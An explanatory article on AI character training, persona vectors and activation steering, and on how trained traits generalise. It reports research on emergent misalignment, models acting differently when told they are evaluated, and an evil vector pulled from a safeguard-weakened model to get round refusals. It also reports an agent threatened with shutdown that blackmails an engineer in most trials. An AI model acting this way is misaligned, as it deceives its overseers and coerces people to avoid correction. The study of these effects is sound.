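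The student writes 10,000 descriptions of itself, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, which ask for things like a diary entry, a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. In one, two copies of the sarcastic model had a very detailed discussion about watching paint dry. Half of the conversations use instructions that leave the model free to pursue whatever it wants, and the other half use instructions that invite it to reflect.

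The model writes these self-descriptions and conversations with the trait statements in its system prompt. The researchers then remove the statements and train the model to reproduce the texts, one token at a time, in a single pass. The texts total about 8 million tokens per character, in addition to about 6 million for preference training.

The self-descriptions add detail that the specification lacks, which works well for a character defined by temperament. A character with a life story would be harder, because the model could invent a different family for Hobday in each of a thousand biographies and then be trained on all of them.

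### Which traits the trained models prefer

Maiya and colleagues used a revealed-preference test rather than rely on questionnaires, which are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. They gave the model a system prompt containing two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", with an instruction to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each trait, as in chess, where a win earns more points against a stronger opponent.

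Before training, the three models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, the average correlation rose to 0.87. The ratings also spread out, meaning the models favoured some traits and avoided others more consistently. Training also reduced traits that the specifications did not address. For example, the flourishing and loving personas both became less arrogant, although their specifications describe only what the persona should be like.

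GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen replies and also judges this test, so it may label a student's replies "gentle" because they resemble the gentle answers it wrote for training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters and other judges.

### Telling the model to drop the role

To compare training with instructions, Maiya and colleagues had models answer 500 prompts in character, then repeated the prompts with an added instruction to stop role-playing. They used eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They had trained a small classifier on the original replies, and they used it to identify which of the 11 personas each new reply came from. They scored the classifier with F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and reaches 1 when there are none.

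Models given the character only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, kept Llama and Gemma in character well but did badly on Qwen. Trained models scored highest on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those given only preference training.

The classifier was trained on the same 11 personas and had to choose one of them, with no option for "ordinary assistant". The test therefore shows whether a persona remains recognizable, but provides little evidence of how well the model plays it.

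Robustness can also reduce a user's control. One of the eight instructions was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style," which an ordinary user might well ask for. If Hobday stays gruff after such a request, his creator has a stable character, but the boat owner has less control over him.

In another experiment, the original model, which had no character training, wrote the first reply. A trained model then answered the follow-up message "Tell me more". The first reply sounds like the Assistant, so it is evidence against the new character. After preference training alone, the classifier's F1 scores for the second reply were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both training stages, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

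This is the best evidence for the introspection stage, but it doesn't show that writing about oneself causes the effect, because the second stage also more than doubles the amount of training text. Maiya and colleagues did not test an equal amount of other in-character text, nor did they test prompted models on the follow-up.

### Coherence and accuracy

A model that stays in character through every attempt to break the persona can still be unpleasant to talk to. Asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, Llama steered towards sarcasm replied with a barely coherent string of capitals and hyphens. The trained version congratulated the user on their "meticulous fact-checking". GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of replies like these and picked the more coherent one, given the intended persona. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the replies were swapped. The table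 shows how often the fully trained model won.

| Fully trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Preference training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's result against prompting is close to a tie, given its standard error of 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when it followed a written persona. Training may therefore add little coherence to a model that already plays roles without much exaggeration.

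They also ran five standard benchmarks on the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas. The scores here are percentages from two of them: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and ARC Challenge, which has school science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama, ARC Challenge | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
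| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, ARC Challenge | 59.0 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, ARC Challenge | 59.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The misaligned persona lost the most, possibly by design, because it was specified to give plausible but misleading advice. The benign personas also had notable losses, although Maiya and colleagues describe the misaligned persona's as the only ones. Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, roughly six times the standard error, and Llama lost about three points on several benchmarks with the flourishing persona. Some scores rose, including Qwen's by more than ten points on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Training a benign character can evidently make a model somewhat less accurate, so a creator who does this should test the model's factual accuracy as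 well as its behavior.

### Earlier role-play training

Researchers trained models to play characters before Maiya and colleagues published their method. *Character-LLM* (2023) trained a separate model for each of several figures, including Beethoven and Cleopatra, on scenes that another model reconstructed from biographical material. In some scenes, the character failed to understand things from outside their own time. *RoleLLM* (2023) used OpenAI's models to generate dialogue for 100 characters, then trained open models to play whichever character the prompt named.

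The collections have since grown. CoSER, which *OSPD* (2026) uses for training, covers 17,966 characters from 771 books. Companies also make their own data. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes 25 characters, each with one version for male users and one for female users. A commercial model played the characters, another model played the users, and their conversations became the training data. *ArcANE* (2026) built 14,671 preference pairs from novels. Each pair contains two replies from the same character at different points in the story, to train the model to match the stage the character has reached.

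Most of this work makes a model better at playing whatever character the prompt describes, whereas character training changes the model's default character, the one it has when the prompt doesn't specify any. Interconnects also distinguishes character training from collections such as PersonaHub, which use thousands of personas to make training data more varied, not to give a model any one of them.

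Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared ways of giving a model a persona, using 15 historical figures such as Charles Darwin. All but one method kept the persona's system prompt on, so the results show what training adds to instructions. The exception used biographical facts instead of the prompt. With the prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its name, era and occupation in character. On open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a model judge gave it 59 out of 100 for staying in character. After training on 300 sample questions and answers, it scored 87.

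Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a character would stand by its beliefs. They put a false claim from the character's era into the conversation as if the model had just made it, for example that an invisible ether carries light, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended the claim 14% of the time after training on the 300 examples and 62% of the time after the full procedure from Maiya and colleagues. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 17% and 42%. The fully trained Llama defended only 13.5% of false claims that the character would have rejected, so it was not simply defending any claim attributed to it.

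That is encouraging for a creator who wants Hobday to keep to his verdict when the boat owner objects, which adjectives in a prompt do little to ensure. The same firmness is a drawback if his verdict is wrong. The experiment can't show what made the difference, because the two kinds of training used different teachers, methods and kinds of text.

### Replications and larger models

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission, tested the 11 adapters that Maiya and colleagues had released for Qwen 2.5 7B. It used *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models compare one another's answers against a trait specification and software turns the verdicts into ratings. On average, training raised a model's rating on its own persona by 156 points. The gain was smallest for the flourishing persona, at 15 points, probably because Qwen's post-training had already brought it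 close to that persona.

Instructions alone also worked well for the humorous, nonchalant, poetic and sarcastic personas, and later experiments have found other cases where a short prompt matches fine-tuning. For the mathematical persona, however, training raised the rating by 223 points, while prompting lowered it by 26. Training a model on sarcasm also raised its misalignment rating by 140 points, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Prompting for sarcasm did not have this effect. All of these ratings come from one model's answers to dilemmas about AI risk, which are poorly suited to measuring poetic or mathematical traits.

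The same submission examined what happens when a creator adds instructions to a trained character. It paired each of three trained personas with each of three prompted ones. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the answers were, but only 43% of the variation in how misaligned they were. A loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned training, while a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. The creator's control therefore depends on which character the provider trained and whether the new instructions go with or against the model's earlier post-training.

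Maiya and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on size is mixed. mo trained the sycophantic persona into Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model agreed that the Earth is flat, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but still described the Earth as an oblate spheroid. The larger model's trait preferences also changed less. But in the experiment with historical figures, the 70-billion-parameter model was the more committed of the two, although those models came from different families. mo's replication covered only one persona and had a small budget.

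In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to avoid financial risk to a specified degree. They found that model family mattered more than size. They used on-policy distillation instead of preference pairs. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer without instructions. A frozen copy, the teacher, processes that answer with the trait specification in its system prompt, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Since both start as the same model, the student does not pick up another model's style. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* also suggests this change, partly because direct preference optimization works less well on models that reason before they answer.

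All four models followed the specification when it was in the prompt. Without it, the trained Gemma models behaved almost as if it were still there, but training had changed the Qwen models much less. When the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by placing the decision within a longer task or having the model act through a software tool, the best trained version of each Qwen model did better than the same model with the specification in its prompt. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training because it uses the best of 12 attempts.

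In the trait specification, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made the result worse. If this holds for other traits, a creator should write a trait specification differently from a prompt, where sample dialogue is often the most useful part. As a side effect, the training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

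*Persona Cartography* found, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, that multiplying an adapter's numbers by a larger factor strengthened its trait and multiplying them by a negative factor reversed it. Adding two adapters together combined their traits, but taking these changes too far made the model less capable. Even adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, worked. The paper also trained a control adapter meant to leave all five personality traits unchanged, but this adapter changed how often Llama apologized for mistakes it had not made by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

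## Can traits be adjusted directly inside the network?

Activation steering changes the temporary numbers a network computes as it produces each token, rather than the stored numbers that an adapter changes. Whoever runs the model can therefore choose a different trait or strength for each reply without retraining it.

### A trait as a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) uses a Qwen model with 40 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

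A single number in the list rarely means anything a person would recognize. But the lists for blunt replies differ from the lists for tactful ones in a fairly consistent way, and averaging over many replies brings out the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{trait}}$ is the average activation when the model shows the trait, and $\bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$ is the average when it does not. The result, $v$, is a list of the same length, and it serves as the trait's direction. To steer the model, software adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation at a chosen layer:

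$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. A negative value pushes away from the trait.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. They average (4, 1) over many blunt replies and (1, 2) over many tactful ones, so the direction for bluntness is the difference, (3, −1). The boat owner asks Len Hobday about her pump, and the activation is (2, 2). Adding the direction at a strength of 0.5 gives (2 + 1.5, 2 − 0.5) = (3.5, 1.5), which is close to the blunt average. Adding it at a strength of 2 gives (8, 0), which is far past the blunt average, in a region where the later layers may have had little training.

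### From a written trait to a tested vector

In early versions of this technique, researchers wrote contrasting examples by hand. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated this work, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes their method, which needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description.

A language model turns a description of a trait into system prompts, some that encourage the trait and some that discourage it, and into questions likely to reveal it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Software then averages the activations over the tokens of each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other to get a persona vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same pipeline to produce vectors for 240 traits, with five pairs of prompts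 for each.

The last step is to add the vector to the model and see how its output changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, concentrating on three traits. The "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

This test is necessary because a direction can accompany a behaviour without causing it, as Yap's results show. He found two directions in the same layer, one for eagerness to use software tools and one for willingness to take risks. Both predicted their traits from the activations about equally well, explaining 79% of the variation. Adding the first made the model use more tools, but adding the second only made it do less of everything.

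The pipeline also depends on the model giving examples of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an evil vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They instead extracted the vector from a retrained version with weaker safeguards and added it to the original. The average evil score rose as high as 62 out of 100, though scores varied greatly. When the model still refused, it typically began reasoning towards harmful content, then returned to its safety policy before answering.

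### Reading a shift before it reaches the text

A trait direction can also measure without changing anything. The projection of an activation $h$ onto the direction $v$ says how far the activation lies along it:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the length of $v$. In the two-number example, the average tactful reply scores 0.3, the average blunt reply 3.5, and the boat owner's question 1.3. Before the model has written any of its reply, its score is already closer to the tactful average than to the blunt one.

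Anthropic tested this with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Readings taken before each reply predicted how evil, sycophantic or fabricated it would be. A product could in principle warn the boat owner that Hobday is about to tell her what she wants to hear.

The same measurement helps to predict what further training will do. In one experiment, models trained on wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to make things up. To catch such data before training, the method measures how far the replies in a dataset differ, along each trait direction, from the replies the model would have written itself. A large gap towards sycophancy suggests that training on the data will make the model more sycophantic.

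Anthropic's researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples with the largest gaps acquired more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the smallest gaps usually acquired less. This held even after a language model filtered out the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged samples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which scored high on the sycophancy vector. Anyone who trains a companion character on such conversations should probably check it for flattery afterwards.

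### Steering while the model trains

If training pushes a model towards a bad trait, one remedy is to subtract that trait's persona vector whenever the model generates text. In Anthropic's experiments, this reversed the change but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The alternative, called preventative steering, is to add the bad trait's vector during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data would normally move the model 2 units towards sycophancy. If the software adds those 2 units at every training step, the model can fit the data without changing its own parameters in that direction. When the software stops adding them after training, the model is roughly as sycophantic as it was before but has still learned the rest of the material.

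Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, measured the difference on a task where the training was useful. They taught Qwen 2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning to state unfamiliar things also made the model more willing to invent them. Both kinds of steering brought invention back to its original level, but at different costs:

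| Version of the model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Trained, no steering | 93% |
| Trained, then steered while answering | 37% |
| Steered during training only | 79% |

Steering during training left MMLU scores intact, while steering afterwards reduced them substantially. Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering on medical data that did not encourage any bad trait, with a negligible effect on MMLU scores.

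MMLU does not measure safety, however. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the two models Anthropic used and on the larger Qwen 2.5-14B, and also tested whether the models refuse harmful requests. For hallucination, the table compares training without steering to training at the highest steering strength. Attack success is the share of requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, that got a harmful answer.

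| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The intervention changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of that change may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. For sycophancy, the effects on safety were small and inconsistent, and on Llama attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU moved by at most about two points within any series of tests and coherence held steady, so a provider who checked only those two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

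Chen and Arditi suppressed hallucination fully, but Tang and colleagues suppressed it only partly. One likely reason is that Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one. Their training data also differed, and each result in the later audit comes from a single run.

### The five personality dimensions

Evil, sycophancy and hallucination are faults that a provider wants to remove. A character's creator is more likely to care about ordinary traits, such as how outgoing or careful the character is. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, December 2025) looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B that match the Big Five personality traits.

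The researchers had the model fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores. The explanations became character descriptions, which the researchers put in the model's prompt while it answered ten everyday questions. They recorded the activations and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the score for each trait. Unlike a difference of averages between two groups, regression uses the whole range of scores.

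The directions worked well as probes, tools for reading a trait. They cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, although the researchers had not used those adjectives to find the directions.

Steering was less successful. Llama had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best. Pushing along the extraversion direction moved its choices from "I keep in the background" towards "I am the life of the party". When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. Steering also had little noticeable effect on open-ended writing.

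That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to adjust Hobday on top of his written definition, though Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, and other methods add it at every token. The effect also depends on the model. When Zeng and colleagues steered the Big Five traits at every step, the traits shifted readily in Qwen3-8B but much less in gpt-oss-20b.

*Persona Cartography* looks for independent adjustments to the same five traits in the model's weights instead of its activations. It trained one adapter to raise each trait and one to lower it, on six models from three families. Each adapter changed its own trait more than the others. The adapters also stayed fairly independent when combined. With one for low conscientiousness and another for high extraversion, Llama 3.1 8B ended up near the levels that each produced alone, though the effects on the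 other three traits were harder to predict. Changing a trait also affected behavior. For example, a Gemma model with lowered neuroticism showed less frustration with impossible puzzles.

The project also questions whether human personality traits are the right ones to adjust. It used a questionnaire attached to 2,500 conversations to extract the four dimensions on which Llama's own behaviour varied most: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution (how carefully the model qualifies its claims). These may be more useful controls than agreeableness for Hobday, who shows little didacticism or caution.

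### Does a trait work like a dial?

People often describe persona vectors as dials or sliders. A good dial changes only one thing, by an amount that matches how far someone turns it.

Directions for different traits often overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlated directions for the Big Five, such as those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing the directions to be independent made steering much weaker. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, by 18% as much as it made it more nervous. Frising and Balcells, by contrast, found nearly independent directions with their regression method, so the overlap depends partly on how researchers extract the directions.

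Even independent vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. Yap built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The vectors were almost at right angles to one another, so nearly independent, but all five mainly made the model act without asking the user. The deference vector made it less deferential. Yap's measures of autonomy and deference both count questions to the user, which exaggerates the similarity, but separate counts of tool use and risky actions also rose under every vector.

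Traits can also interfere with each other when combined. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair from a set of 19 traits, each at full strength. Both traits appeared in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both largely collapsed in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined two traits that the model did not normally show. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes such interference to the first vector moving the activations away from the region where the second one works. A creator who wants Hobday sarcastic, sombre and impolite would need to test the three vectors together, even if each works well alone.

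Some traits can barely be increased because the model already shows them about as strongly as it can. Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in two models, and those that belong to a helpful assistant, such as patience and resourcefulness, barely increased. Hyperbole increased the most in both models, and impoliteness was among the top five in Qwen3-8B. It would therefore be easier to make Hobday noticeably ruder than noticeably more patient.

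The effect is not proportional to strength either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived from a simplified model that a trait's presence should follow an S-shaped curve as strength increases, and mostly found such curves in tests on eleven real models. In an invented example, Hobday opens with a flat "No" 6% of the time, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of that opening by about 4.5. The chance then rises from 6% to 22%, 56%, 85% and 96%, so equal increases in strength add 16, 34, 29 and 11 percentage points.

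The effect of Yap's tool-use vector reversed as its strength increased. Without steering, the model used no tools in 38% of tasks. At a strength of 2, that share rose to 58%, although the vector was meant to increase tool use. At a strength of 3, it fell to 26%, and the model searched the web almost compulsively.

Steering too strongly ruins the text, but the limit varies with the trait and the method. Yap's autonomy vector still worked at a strength of 3 and produced no usable actions at 5, while his deference vector failed completely at 3. Frising and Balcells got gibberish above 0.4. These strengths can't be compared across studies because the vectors have different lengths.

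Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain that when the steering strength is near zero, the damage to the model's general ability to predict text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. At extreme strengths, the added vector overwhelms everything else in the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The most likely next words under the impoliteness vector then included "rude", "insulting" and "disrespectful". At that point, Hobday is reciting words about rudeness instead of discussing the pump.

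They advise finding the strength at which the text starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest trait expression at an acceptable loss of quality. Better vectors would also help. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared methods on three small models while keeping the text as coherent as ordinary prompting does. A simple difference of averages reached trait scores of only 29 to 35 out of 100. The best method, which imitates the effect of a prompt on the activations, reached 62 to 77. This fits the comparison with trained characters, where steered replies were usually less coherent.

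### Who has access to the activations?

Steering requires software that can read and change activations while the model runs. Providers and people who run open models themselves can do this, but creators and users of hosted products generally cannot. The computing needs are modest for a research group. Yap spent about $250 on rented computers for his whole project, and Zeng and colleagues needed roughly 3 to 13 hours on one high-end processor to test each trait thoroughly.

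A provider could connect a persona vector to a slider in its app. The boat owner could then move the slider, but the provider would still choose the trait, the layer and the maximum strength, and she could not find out what else the vector changed.

People who can steer a model only through text may not be at much of a disadvantage for now. *Mind the coherence gap*, an informal test on two Llama models with ten steering goals, compared plain prompting with a commercial tool that automatically selects and adjusts internal features. Prompting was cheaper and more reliable.

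## How far does trained character spread beyond the training examples?

No provider can write a training example for every conversation. The examples for Len Hobday might cover pumps, heaters and noisy neighbours, and then the boat owner asks him whether to lend her brother money. His answer depends on how the model generalizes, which means how training affects its behaviour in situations the examples didn't cover. Providers want good traits to spread this way, but training can also spread traits that nobody chose, and a chosen trait may appear only in situations much like the examples.

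### What providers write down

Several large providers now publish a trait specification. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists several Claude models as authors alongside Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character but accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives its length as 37 pages. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

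Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all want their models to accept human control. Anthropic ranks support for human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgement for now because, as the technology site The Decoder summarizes it, current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct. Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that a Microsoft model would have to accept shutdown, and would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue self-preservation as a goal in its own right.

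Honesty is a more awkward trait for a character like Hobday, since nearly everything he says about himself is untrue. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic promises high standards of honesty, and the constitution discourages even white lies. These standards apply to sincere statements. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, mentions the exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character. Claude can therefore claim, as Hobday, to have spent forty years in engine rooms. His verdict on the pump is harder to excuse as a performance, because the boat owner may spend money because of it. OpenAI instead lets creators explicitly override truthfulness.

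Anthropic has published the most about how it uses its constitution in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods. The model first trains on invented documents that discuss the constitution or fit with it. It then trains on replies to hard questions, after another copy of Claude has rewritten the replies to match the constitution. Finally, it trains by reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations.

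In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI had a model answer requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt and reason about how they applied. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompt and trained on the reasoning and answers, so that the model could recall the rules by itself. The method covers only safety rules, which are one part of the Model Spec.

Microsoft had not used its draft code in training when it published the document. It opened the draft to public consultation and expects a revised version to guide model development from 2027, so the behaviour of its models in 2026 is not evidence for or against the code.

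### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In a 2025 paper on how trained behaviour spreads, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples was about ethics, people or AI.

The model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of open questions chosen because they brought the effect out, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code showed no such change. Most of the misaligned model's answers were normal even on those questions, so an ordinary user could have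 talked to it for some time before noticing anything.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then examined GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became more active after training on bad data. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them.

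This suggests that training on insecure code made GPT-4o more likely to speak as a villain it could already write, rather than teaching it new bad opinions. Training it on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to bring its behaviour back to normal.

The same thing can happen when the training data contains nothing malicious. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model learned to give outdated names for birds, like those a nineteenth-century naturalist would have used. It then behaved as though it were living in that century, and named the telegraph as an important recent invention. Marks and colleagues mention that it also said there were 38 US states, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889. That figure wasn't in the list of birds. The model inferred a speaker from the names and then answered other questions as that speaker would.

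The rise in the sarcastic Qwen's misalignment rating suggests that training a character's manner of speaking can change more than how it speaks. If the examples for Hobday are mostly curt dismissals, they could equally describe a man who values plain speaking or one who despises his customers. Examples in which he is curt but takes trouble over someone's problem would help rule out the second reading. Persona vectors may predict some of these shifts before training, but only for traits that someone thought to measure.

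### Why asking for the bad code changes the result

Betley and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with almost the same insecure code, in which the user explained that they needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

The persona selection model explains the difference by asking what each example implies about the speaker. Suppose there are only two candidates, $M$, who is malicious, and $G$, who acts in good faith. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the odds between them change as follows:

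$$\frac{P(M \mid x, y)}{P(G \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, M)}{P(y \mid x, G)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely each speaker is to give that reply to that request. Suppose $M$ starts at 1% and $G$ at 99%, and the user asks for ordinary code. A malicious programmer might slip in a security hole 30% of the time, and an honest one might do so by accident 1% of the time. One insecure reply multiplies the odds of $M$ by 30, which raises $M$ from 1% to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%.

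If the user instead asks for insecure code for a class, the malicious programmer complies 95% of the time and the honest one 90%. Each example multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, so after two of them $M$ is still at about 1%. The code is the same in both cases, but when the user has asked for it to be insecure, it provides almost no evidence about who wrote it.

These figures are invented, and the real GPT-4o still gave good answers most of the time after thousands of examples. But the account does predict which version of the data causes trouble, and it suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which two groups, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, developed in 2025. If the training data contains a behaviour the provider does not want, the provider adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the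 model.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When given ordinary prompts without that instruction, the model answered in capitals but in English. The instruction already called for Spanish, so the model could match the training replies without making Spanish a habit, but nothing in the prompt called for capitals.

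A creator with access to training could use this to separate traits that occur together. If the only recordings of a suitable engineer are full of swearing, adding an instruction to swear to the training prompts should let the model learn how he diagnoses faults while picking up less of his swearing. The method works only for traits that someone has noticed and can describe. The model also remains able to swear, so Hobday may well do so if a user asks him to.

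### Character from descriptions alone

A language model can learn a character from statements about it as well as from examples of it speaking. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained language models on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's responses. When they later asked a model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, though nothing in the prompt mentioned the language.

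Hua and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2025 when they trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it is being evaluated. The model began to add type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

If descriptions can do this, the writing about AI in ordinary training data, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew, may also affect how models behave. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. The models chose misaligned actions more often when the data included extra documents about badly behaved AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did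 not remove them.

Because Tice and colleagues controlled the data from the start, they could attribute the difference to the descriptions. But their models were small by 2026 standards, and commercial providers apply far more post-training than they did.

Kutasov and colleagues trained base versions of Claude on descriptions. Their main test was a fictional dilemma in which an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that a man there plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives the agent a chance to blackmail him. A model trained only on generic chat data blackmailed him in 65% of trials. The rate fell to 19% when, before the chat training, the researchers trained the model on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well.

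To write these documents, Claude started with about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and then wrote the texts. Some criticise the constitution, because the researchers wanted the collection to resemble real writing about a real document. Many of the stories show an AI in an ordinary difficult conversation, and the narrator describes how it handles criticism or sets a boundary. The stories were not about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut the rates of bad behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the stories' attention to psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

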